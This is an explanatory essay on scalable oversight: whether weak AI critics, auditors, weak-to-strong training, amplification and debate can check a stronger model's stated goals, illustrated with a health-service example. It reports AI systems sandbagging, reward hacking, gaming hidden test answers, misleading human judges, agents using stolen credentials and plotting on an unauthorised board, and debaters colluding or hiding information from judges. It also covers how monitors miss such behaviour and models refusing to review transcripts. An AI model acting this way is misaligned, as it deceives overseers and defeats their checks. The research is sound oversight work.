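If critics often waste the evidence they have, developers could train them to use it better. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an overseer that specialises in the behaviour of one other model. Its training data would come from many short programs, each of which would change something about the examined model, such as its prompt or weights, and measure the effect. The overseer would learn to predict these effects, then practise on harder problems with checkable answers, and finally learn to turn plain-language questions into new programs.

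One program in the plan checks for sandbagging. It generates 20 tasks and gives each to the examined model twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another model rates the skill of the replies from 0 to 10. The check is positive if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The program relies on a second run and an explicit rule for comparing the results, as did the monitors that averaged 90.0% in Xu's experiment.

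Training the examined model can reveal abilities that its replies don't show. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a blue team tried to pick out models that a red team had trained to hide their abilities. The blue team could not do this reliably by studying the models' behaviour from the outside, because the models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Training them on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out their full ability. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a developer who treated every improvement as a sign of sandbagging would wrongly flag some honest models.

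Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running a program shows the true result. That is a fair point, but a program can still measure the wrong thing. For the health-service goal, a program could compare the system's plans for curable patients with its plans for incurable ones, but it could not measure what those plans would do to real patients. The July 2026 proposal describes work still to be done, so it offers no evidence yet about how well such an overseer would perform.

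### How reliable are AI auditors?

METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. People checked part of it for sandbagging and reward hacking (here, cheating on the task). The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misconduct at a 5% false alarm rate.

Access to the agent's reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because cheating shows up in the code an agent writes, whereas much sandbagging leaves no trace in the output. However, METR produced most of the sandbagging by instructing a model to underperform and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning, and the results were often more obvious than real cases might be.

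A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated these tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. So a year of rapid progress seems to have improved sandbagging detection little, as one would expect if some transcripts don't contain the evidence. Two other strong models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, though Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals.

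The harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance. An estimate of how common bad goals are would be little help to a developer deciding about one particular goal.

However, false alarms are a much smaller problem when reviewing goals than when auditing transcripts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct. An auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 80 of them, along with 495 innocent transcripts. A critic of the health-service goal reviews only one short statement, so people have time to read even a long list of doubtful objections.

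Giving a critic more to read can also mislead it. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them enormous, and it relied heavily on AI analysts. Semafor reports that these analysts sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents they were investigating. One failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. Another suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had received "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where the agents were plotting with one another.

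A critic that reads the health system's explanation of its goal could be persuaded in the same way, even if the explanation is sincere. Developers could reduce this risk by having the critic write down its objections to the fourteen words before it reads anything else. If it later withdrew an objection, people could check whether it had learned a relevant fact or merely adopted the system's view of illness.

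## What happens when a strong model is trained on a weak model's judgement?

Developers could train the health system on a weak model's labels for its decisions, as well as asking the weak model to criticise the system's goal. A system trained this way often has better judgement than the weak model, which at first sight suggests that a weak critic might be enough.

### Learning from a worse teacher

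Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured this effect at OpenAI in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on the correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

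The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the small model and the perfectly taught large one that the weak labels achieve:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{large model taught by small} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model taught with correct answers} - \text{small model}}$$

Suppose the small model judges 60% of the health system's decisions correctly. The large model judges 75% correctly after training on the small model's labels, and 90% after training on correct labels. The PGR is then $(75-60)/(90-60) = 0.5$. A large model that copied all of the small model's judgements, including the mistakes, would score 0.

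On language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. It typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the teacher's labels. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

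The worst results came from reward modelling, predicting which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging for using weaker models to critique goals, because reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to judging what people want.

Too much training also harmed students that were far more capable than their teachers. Their accuracy often rose and then fell before they had seen every example once, because they had begun to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding that point requires correct answers to check against. More labels from the same teacher wouldn't solve this, since Burns and colleagues expect a student with unlimited labels to copy its teacher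 exactly.

Mathematical work on simple networks supports this picture. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds that with plenty of data the student corrects its teacher's labels early on, and that further training can then make the student worse. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions the student improves less, or not at all.

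### Which improvements held up

EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The group then tried to widen the margin by having the student relabel its own training data, discarding suspicious labels, and changing how training penalised errors. None of these methods helped consistently. Changing the penalty to encourage confidence did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is only weak statistical evidence of a benefit. It may still work for larger students, where Burns and colleagues saw most of its effect.

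Later results from Anthropic show that ordinary training doesn't always draw out nearly everything the strong model knows, although EleutherAI had suggested it might for these tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. The task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the Claude agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

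The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on code (0.47). Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was not statistically significant.

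Some agents also gamed the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score went up. The researchers disqualified the entries that cheated, but they had not predicted any of these tricks.

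### Where the extra knowledge comes from

A PGR of 0.97 reflects the student's abilities far more than the teacher's, which the experiment does not improve. The missing knowledge comes from the student, much as it came from the stronger models that improved their answers after reading a weaker model's comments. The labels mainly affect which parts of its existing knowledge the student uses.

One method that the Claude agents devised estimates where the teacher is unreliable and, in those places, relies on the strong model's preferences from before training. On Claude Sonnet 4, this method failed because the strong model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences too crudely, by forcing a one-letter choice. They may be right, but the method still had no way to correct the labels without the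 strong model's own view.

Burns and colleagues found similar evidence inside their models. They used correct answers to train a simple classifier on the large model's internal activity, and it scored 72% on average. After the large model had learned from weak labels, the same kind of classifier scored 78%, so even flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find in that activity.

For the health service, this process could work well on flaws the system already understands. Suppose the weak model marks some decisions to end cancer screening as good, because it doesn't know how screening affects the records. If the weak model's mistakes are scattered, a system that knows medicine may treat them as noise. But the mistakes may follow a simple rule, such as approving whatever lowers the recorded total, and the system could easily learn that rule instead. Burns and colleagues found that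 students did better when their teachers' errors were harder to imitate.

In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, which is encouraging. But those students had no special familiarity with the habits of small models, whereas a future system trained on a lot of human text will be very good at predicting what people would say. For that system, "what my supervisors would approve" may be at least as easy to learn as "what is good for patients".

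The process also needs the strong model to have some idea of what people want. The training text for the models in these experiments probably included many of the tasks, or similar ones. Burns and colleagues did find one case without this advantage. An old image classifier called AlexNet taught a model that had learned only from unlabelled pictures, and the student did much better than its teacher. But pictures fall into recognisable kinds whether or not anyone has labelled them. It is less clear that the health system already contains a correct answer about screening, since even epidemiologists might disagree about what that answer is.

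Developers also couldn't measure the recovered gap for goals, because the formula requires a score against correct answers. EleutherAI similarly argues that even a student model that has learned the right thing needs to be checked against something more reliable than the supervision that trained it.

### Training against a fixed critic

Burns and colleagues trained a model on a fixed set of labels and left open what would happen if another model were then optimised against it. This matters because developers often use a judge's score as a reward. Over thousands of steps, the model being trained produces new answers, and training reinforces those that score well.

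Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go-playing program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength quickly becomes a bad player, because it learns moves that work on that opponent but would lose badly to a strong one. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, says that playing too many weak opponents made his own game worse in the same way. He expects any fixed reward to fail like this if a system optimises against it for long enough, because the system eventually finds where the reward differs from real performance.

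In one experiment in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a strong model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for the score that a smaller model gave its solutions. The score stopped tracking correctness, and they ended each round of training when fewer than 20% of the answers were right. Retraining the smaller model on the solutions that had fooled it generally delayed this failure, but required knowing which solutions were wrong.

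*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a gentler version of the same decline. When a language model's verdict was the only reward, this judge became steadily less accurate as the trained model learned which wrong answers the judge would accept. As in the experiments at OpenAI, nobody could have identified the best time to stop training without the correct answers.

Models can also learn to mislead human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards that imitated human judgement, then asked people to check the models' answers. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On reading-comprehension questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70%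 with another.

Without being told to mislead anyone, these models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. The evaluators had only three minutes per question and ten per program, so more careful reviewers might have done better. Careful reviewers of a stated goal would have much more time, but they would have no correct answer to compare it with.

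Rewarding a model for changing someone's mind seems especially risky. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models with a reward for shifting a listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, the models went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. A developer who rewarded the health system each time its critic withdrew an objection would create a similar incentive.

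Training with a weak supervisor can still succeed. A 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues tried to recover the full ability of models that were deliberately underperforming. According to The Decoder's report, reinforcement learning from a weak supervisor alone failed almost every time, because the models learned to give convincing wrong answers. When the researchers first trained the models on the supervisor's own demonstrations, reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of full performance. But with a very weak supervisor, recovery on mathematics fell from 88% to 36% if the model could tell training from real use.

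The health system is sincere and isn't holding back its abilities, so these recovery rates don't directly apply to it. A weak critic could demonstrate sensible choices about dialysis or screening, which might well give training a better start than a reward alone. But it couldn't demonstrate how to avoid a danger it can't foresee, such as the migraine drug.

### Making the strong model easier to check

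Developers can train a system to produce work that a weaker model can check, rather than rewarding it only for winning approval. Kirchner and colleagues had a strong model play two roles. In the honest role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that a smaller verifier accepted, and in the other, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from both roles. The verifiers became harder to fool, and people with 45 seconds per solution became better at judging those from the honest role. By contrast, a model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that people struggled to follow.

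This method has limits that matter when the capability gap is large. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the strong model's computing power, but became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth. The strong model also got only roughly 60% of answers right, compared with 80% for a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss of accuracy in their experiment by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a single model trained to be both correct and easy to check was right 22.3% of the time. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

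It's hard to see how the method would help with the health-service goal, which is already easy to read but hard to think through. Training for checkability might be more useful if the system also had to explain step by step why its goal was safe, since the critic could then examine each step. But training the verifier requires correctly labelled examples of sound and unsound explanations. Nobody has a simple test of whether a plainer statement of a goal describes the same goal, whereas a rewritten mathematics solution is easy to compare with the original because both end in an answer.

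### What approval is worth after training

Suppose developers reward the health system whenever the critic finds nothing wrong with its stated goal. The system might state any of 100 goals, half of them flawed, and the critic catches 90% of the flawed goals but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore approves 45 sound goals and 5 flawed ones. If training leaves only these 50 goals, in the same proportions, then 10% of the system's possible stated goals are flawed, down from 50%.

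That is a real improvement, but the critic can't help any further. It catches none of the flawed goals that remain, so it will approve the system's new goal whether or not the goal is sound, and a second approval adds no evidence.

The share of flawed goals could also grow. A flawed goal can make good results easier to achieve, and developers would probably reward the health system for results as well. If the combined rewards made each of the 5 flawed goals ten times as common relative to the sound ones, 53% of the system's stated goals would be flawed, and the critic would approve all of them.

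Training a system on the critic's judgement of its stated goals also weakens the assumption that those statements are sincere. The system might learn to satisfy the critic by adopting a safer goal or by describing its old goal in more acceptable words, and it would receive the same reward either way.

Training can change a system's behaviour while its words stay the same. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) asked models to stay within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. The models learned to write answers up to three times too long, while their written reasoning was still mostly about keeping to the limit. Across this and two other tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model had exploited the faulty reward.

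The models in that study described how they would handle a particular request, which isn't quite the same as stating a goal. Still, if developers rewarded the health system for results that closing dialysis units would improve, it might start closing them while still saying it wanted to keep people well. A critic could correctly find nothing dangerous in that statement. Yan and Hewitt got more candid reasoning by having a model infer what the reward actually favoured and adding that description to the instructions during training. A goal critic would benefit from the same description, since it shows what training has encouraged the system to do.

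### Can developers keep some critics out of training?

The obvious remedy is to train with one critic and save another for the final review. This helps because training cannot directly teach the system to satisfy a critic that wasn't used in it. It helps more if the second critic overlooks different things from the first.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues held out their human evaluators in this way. The models never trained on the evaluators' verdicts but still became better at fooling them. In programming, the models were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts, presumably because the evaluators also relied on simple tests. Programs that exploited the reward therefore often fooled the evaluators too.

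Kirchner and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in mathematics. Wrong solutions that were harder for small verifiers to detect were also harder for people to detect, though they warn that this part of their human study had design flaws. This is another reason to choose critics from different model families, preferably with different training data.

Repeated use also turns a held-out critic into a training signal. The Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment never saw the test answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions over hundreds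 of hours of work. They recommend testing the agents' ideas on new datasets.

Developers could just as easily overuse a critic of goals without meaning to. Suppose they train a new version of the health system every time the held-out critic objects, and every version has a flawed goal. If the critic has an independent 10% chance of missing each flaw, there is an 88% chance that it will approve one of the first 20 versions ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). The developers would then release a flawed system that the critic had approved, even though the critic had never been part of its training.

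Developers can reduce this risk by recording every attempt and rethinking the goal when the critic objects, instead of retraining the model until the objection disappears. Rewriting the goal by hand also adapts it to the critic, but people make only a few attempts and can ask whether each change deals with the harm or just avoids the criticism. Developers could also use a new critic for each final review, though they would soon run out of critics if only a few trusted models had different blind spots.

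## Can debate or breaking a question into parts extend a weak critic's reach?

Developers who run short of trusted critics could try amplification or debate to get more out of the ones they have. "Is this goal safe?" is a very big question for a weak model to answer at once. Amplification breaks it into questions small enough for the model to answer. In debate, a second strong system searches for problems with the goal, so the weak model only has to judge the arguments.

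### Splitting up "is this goal safe?"

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, which starts with a person and a model that is not yet good at the task. The person takes a hard question, thinks of a sub-question that would help, and asks a copy of the model. After several rounds, the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to predict the answer that this team of the person and the copies would give. The trained model can handle harder sub-questions, and the process repeats. To review a single goal, developers could use the team without this training.

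The paper's worked example compares two designs for a public transit system. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question leads to questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, which lead to smaller questions in turn.

For the health-service goal, the question could be split like this:

1. How can a day of illness disappear from the total? People might stay well, recover sooner, die, move abroad or never get a diagnosis, or someone might change the records.
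2. What could a health service do to make each of these more common? To reduce diagnoses, for example, it could lengthen waits, raise thresholds or stop inviting people to screening.
3. Who would be worse off? If screening stopped, it would be patients whose cancers doctors then found too late.

None of this takes a clever model. A weak critic that overlooks screening when asked whether the goal is safe may well think of it when asked how doctors find disease in people who feel fine. Splitting the question also makes it easier to spot another flaw, that the system could pay chronically ill people to emigrate.

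More questions also mean more false alarms. If 40 copies each answer one sub-question, and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting to something harmless, at least one copy will object to a sound goal 87% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{40}$). People can review the objections and throw out the bad ones, but without that review the team's verdict would be nearly worthless.

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split up the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, and the researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

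### Where splitting fails

Breaking a question into parts requires somebody to think of the right sub-question. The split above works because it starts from the ways a day of illness can vanish. Someone who started from budgets, staffing and hospital buildings would ask many sensible questions but might never ask about the patients who die. The results would not show this omission, since every copy would have answered its own question correctly. Language models' trouble with omissions therefore recurs in the list of questions.

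Splitting also adds no knowledge that the copies lack. A thousand copies could no more name the migraine drug than one could.

Some dangers appear only when two plans are combined. Suppose one copy of the critic reviews a plan to move long-term patients onto a separate social-care register and finds it harmless because their care continues. Another copy reviews a plan to pay hospitals for lowering their recorded patient totals and finds it harmless as long as the records are accurate. Together, the plans pay hospitals to move sick people off their records. Developers could have copies check combinations, but 40 plans make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

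Other judgements don't split well. Copies could estimate the benefits and harms of screening separately, but someone still has to weigh them against each other. Christiano and colleagues accept that combining answers takes value judgements. They hope the model will learn these from people as it learns the task, but this would be difficult for a critic that developers chose for being weak.

### A second strong system as the attacker

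*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different way to find the right sub-question, which is to reward an opponent for finding it. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks a winner. One model's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In the health service example, a second strong system would attack the stated goal, the health system would defend it, and the weak trusted model would judge. The attacker might argue that the goal rewards ending cancer screening. The defender replies that early treatment shortens illness, so screening should lower the total. The attacker then points to the woman with a slow cancer, who is recorded as ill three years before she would have noticed anything. The judge now only has to decide whether the count starts at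 diagnosis, which a small model can do even if it would never have identified the screening problem itself.

Debates can stay short because the two sides argue only about the point where they disagree. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose one debater says there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the judge can test only one number. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range, says which half is wrong, and does the same with that half. After about 20 rounds, the two disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

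The paper proves that debaters with unlimited computing power could use this approach to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, even with a judge limited to fairly quick calculations. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Practical debaters could achieve far less, because the opponent always has to know which half is wrong.

The original design also doesn't force either debater to lie, since both may give the same answer and compete to support it best. An attacker that must always attack, however, has to object even to sound goals, and it may be very good at making those objections convincing. It would be better to let the attacker concede and to reward it for correct concessions, though developers would need a way to check whether they were correct.

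### What if the attacker doesn't attack?

Debate helps only if the attacker tries to win. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both sides for seeming honest, because the two sides could then cooperate on lies that sound consistent. Two systems from the same company might cooperate even without that reward if they shared an aim. The attacker could make a few feeble objections and lose, and the goal would then appear to a weak judge to have survived a serious attack.

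Debaters can also stay silent about a flaw without any bad intent. Irving and colleagues want debaters of matched strength, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute, and they suggest using the same model for both sides. That guarantees an even match, but both sides will overlook the same things. If both assume that fewer recorded days of illness means healthier people, neither will raise screening, and the judge won't get to consider that objection. A model from another developer would probably be a better attacker here, even if the match were less even.

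An attacker can also win honestly and still mislead people. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a protocol in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and risks losing only when a report is wrong by more than a fixed tolerance. The debater can bias every report slightly and still be very likely to win. These small biases can carry information about an unrelated matter, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers suggest checking for errors that persist across rounds, which limits the debater's ability to do this but doesn't eliminate it.

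An attacker has a cruder version of the same freedom when it chooses its objections. It could win by showing that the health-service goal rewards deleting records, without ever mentioning the dialysis units. The verdict that the goal is flawed would be correct, and people would then fix the clause about records. But the flaw involving the dialysis units would remain because the attacker chose not to raise it.

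### Does the judge lack the facts or the ability?

Debate is hard to test with debaters far cleverer than the judge, so researchers have mostly hidden information from the judge instead. Irving and colleagues tested a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar first committed to their answers and then took turns choosing the pixels, it was correct 88.9% of the time. The improvement came from more useful pixels, since the judge's ability to read them was unchanged.

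Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a simpler method than debate, in which people answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to read. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

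This experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and five people in each group. To keep the study to non-experts, the researchers left out one person from each group who did far better than the rest without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions). More importantly, the assistant mainly supplied facts, and the researchers expected people to be better than it at putting those facts together. A weak critic is worse at this than the stronger system it critiques.

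Later experiments used real debates about stories. Julian Michael, who worked on some of them, reviewed the results in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The judge had not read the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could show the judge verified quotations. For comparison, a single adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time, so a judge who guessed would score 50% either way. With human debaters, including about half of New York University's debate team, judges did significantly better after a debate than with an adviser.

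Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same with language models in 2024, and their judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. A more skilled single adviser made judges less accurate, partly because the AI judge believed the adviser around 90% of the time. A follow-up study with a better-calibrated judge still found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

But according to the same talk, debate didn't help when Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge debates about exam questions, with no hidden text to quote from. This is the test that most resembles a large capability gap, and the result fits the Elo projections, in which a debate judge 400 points behind does barely better than chance.

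For the health-service goal, debate should therefore help most where the judge is badly informed. Just as a debater can quote a story, an attacker can quote a medical study on slow cancers, and the judge can check the quotation. There is nothing to quote about the migraine drug, so the attacker would have to explain its own reasoning about how the drug works, and the judge would have to follow it.

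Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online crowdworkers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if someone split the task into many small ones and AIs debated the relevant points in front of them. He thinks evaluating research at the level of top human experts is substantially easier than evaluating superhuman work. Goals may also be easier to evaluate than string theory, since anyone can understand "these patients will die", although it is difficult to judge whether they will.

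Results from 2026 are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found the benefits described in their titles. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* is more pessimistic. Its debate instructions vary a speaker's style while keeping the facts, stance and conclusion fixed, which helps separate an argument's content from how it sounds.

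A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that oversight experiments have mostly tested whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they find the real error. Their collection contains worked solutions in subjects from surgery to computer programming, with experts' notes on the errors. One part consists of arguments about code that reach the right verdict but misidentify the bug. If a judge rejected the health-service goal because of an imaginary privacy problem, the verdict would be right, but people would then rewrite the wrong part of the goal and deaths would still count as a success.

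All these debates were probably short. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when models argue, their accuracy decays and the exchange breaks down after a few turns, while people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. He doesn't expect a superintelligent model to have this trouble. Today's results could therefore understate how much debate will help a weak judge, or they could miss problems that only appear in long arguments.

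### Arguments that nobody can fault

The best-known problem of this kind came from debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes experiments in which one debater defended the right answer to a physics problem and another defended a wrong one. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question. Because they lacked ability in physics, these experiments resemble the situation of a weak critic more closely than the debates about stories do.

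At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions or changing what their words meant. The researchers stopped these tricks by making both sides commit to explicit claims and by asking a teammate who had not seen the later debate what an earlier statement meant. But dishonest debaters could still build long, plausible arguments containing a mistake that the honest debater couldn't find, even when the honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong.

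Obfuscated arguments like these are surprisingly easy to construct. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, $F$. The debater picks some statement $A$ that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F$$

Exactly one of the two assertions is false. If $A$ is true, the second assertion is false, because $F$ is false. If $A$ is false, the first assertion is false. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would find the false one less than 10% of the time.

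The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Sound arguments in the physics debates were also long, and some had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. Experts often knew the answer from experience with similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check. That experience also doesn't help experts find a mistake in an argument that takes a very different approach.

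A sincere health system could produce an obfuscated argument by accident. Suppose it argues that none of the thousand treatments it might recommend hides the symptoms of a serious disease, and gives a short reason for each. The attacker has seen many targets go wrong and suspects that at least one treatment hides such symptoms, but it can't say which. The migraine drug on the list does hide them, yet every reason the judge checks looks fine.

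Obfuscation protects a flaw only when the attacker can't locate it, but those are the flaws people most wanted a strong attacker to find. An attacker that can point out that "deaths lower the total" wins the debate however long the defence is. An attacker could also use obfuscation itself, by inventing a long chain of events through which a sound goal leads to disaster.

Irving, who hired Barnes at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the problem still has no good solution. He thinks there is a good chance, though no certainty, that any scalable oversight method could run into it, because all of them need models to explain why something is true or false, and no model is strong enough to give a complete explanation. If a model can find the evidence for a claim but not the better evidence against it, the claim is accepted by default.

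Amplification has a similar problem. In a comment below the 2020 post, one of its authors explains that a question can be split into sub-questions that the helpers can't answer. People can't always tell a bad split that gave a wrong answer from a good split that gave a right one without working through the entire tree of sub-questions.

### Making the defender carry the burden

One remedy is to require debaters to write out a complete argument that a person could check at any point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates of this kind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, and an honest debater can win them with a realistic amount of computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

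Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep debates short by changing who has to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a version in which a prover breaks its claim into sub-claims and an estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one sub-claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error. The debate continues until it reaches a basic claim that a person can judge.

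Suppose the health system splits its argument into 100 sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator is off by only one percentage point and the prover gets almost no reward. The prover therefore loses because it can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, whereas in an ordinary debate the attacker would have lost because it couldn't point to the mistake.

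The proof relies on a property called stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being changed to the wrong answer, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. (An earlier version of the paper defined this differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.) For an argument with $d$ levels, the theorem gives two bounds on the prover's expected reward:

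$$\text{honest prover} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}} \qquad\qquad \text{any prover, on average} \;\leq\; \frac{\Pr[\text{its answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

The first bound assumes that the argument is stable and that the prover can correctly answer every sub-question in it. The second needs neither assumption, so obfuscation doesn't help the prover even when both fail. The margin $\eta$ shrinks as the estimator uses more computation, and the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover as long as each level has few sub-claims.

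This is an advance, but it doesn't settle the question for goals. The second bound is an average over many questions, whereas developers want to know about one goal. It also shows only that a good estimator exists for any given prover, not that training will find it. And the estimator has to be a strong model, so the weak critic could at most replace the person who judges the last basic claim.

The theorem assumes that last judgement is correct, but it may not be when the question is about goals. *Empirical Progress on Debate* argues that an AI wouldn't learn what people want even from a perfectly truthful debate, because the overseer sees only what people asked for, and people may be wrong about what they want. A judge could learn every fact about screening from a debate and still be unsure whether patients would want it.

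Stability is probably the hardest condition for a goal to meet. Suppose the argument for a goal has five levels, with four sub-claims under each claim, which makes 1,024 basic claims. If every one of them has to be true, then $\rho$ is 4 and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096. If each step would still hold when any one of its four sub-claims failed, $\rho$ would be 2 and the reward 1/64. The estimator's computation grows as $1/\eta^2$, so distinguishing good provers from bad ones would take roughly 4,000 times as much computation in the first case as in the second.

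The claim "No plan that scores well will hurt anyone" is fragile, because one harmful plan refutes it. The protocol would tend to reject the health-service goal. It would also reject some sound goals whose defence fails if any one step is wrong, but that is safer than accepting harmful goals. A better goal for the health system would count deaths as well as illness, have independent doctors keep the records, and let patients appeal against any decision to withdraw treatment. Its defenders could then be wrong about one of these protections and still have a good argument.

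## Can trust be passed up a chain of models?

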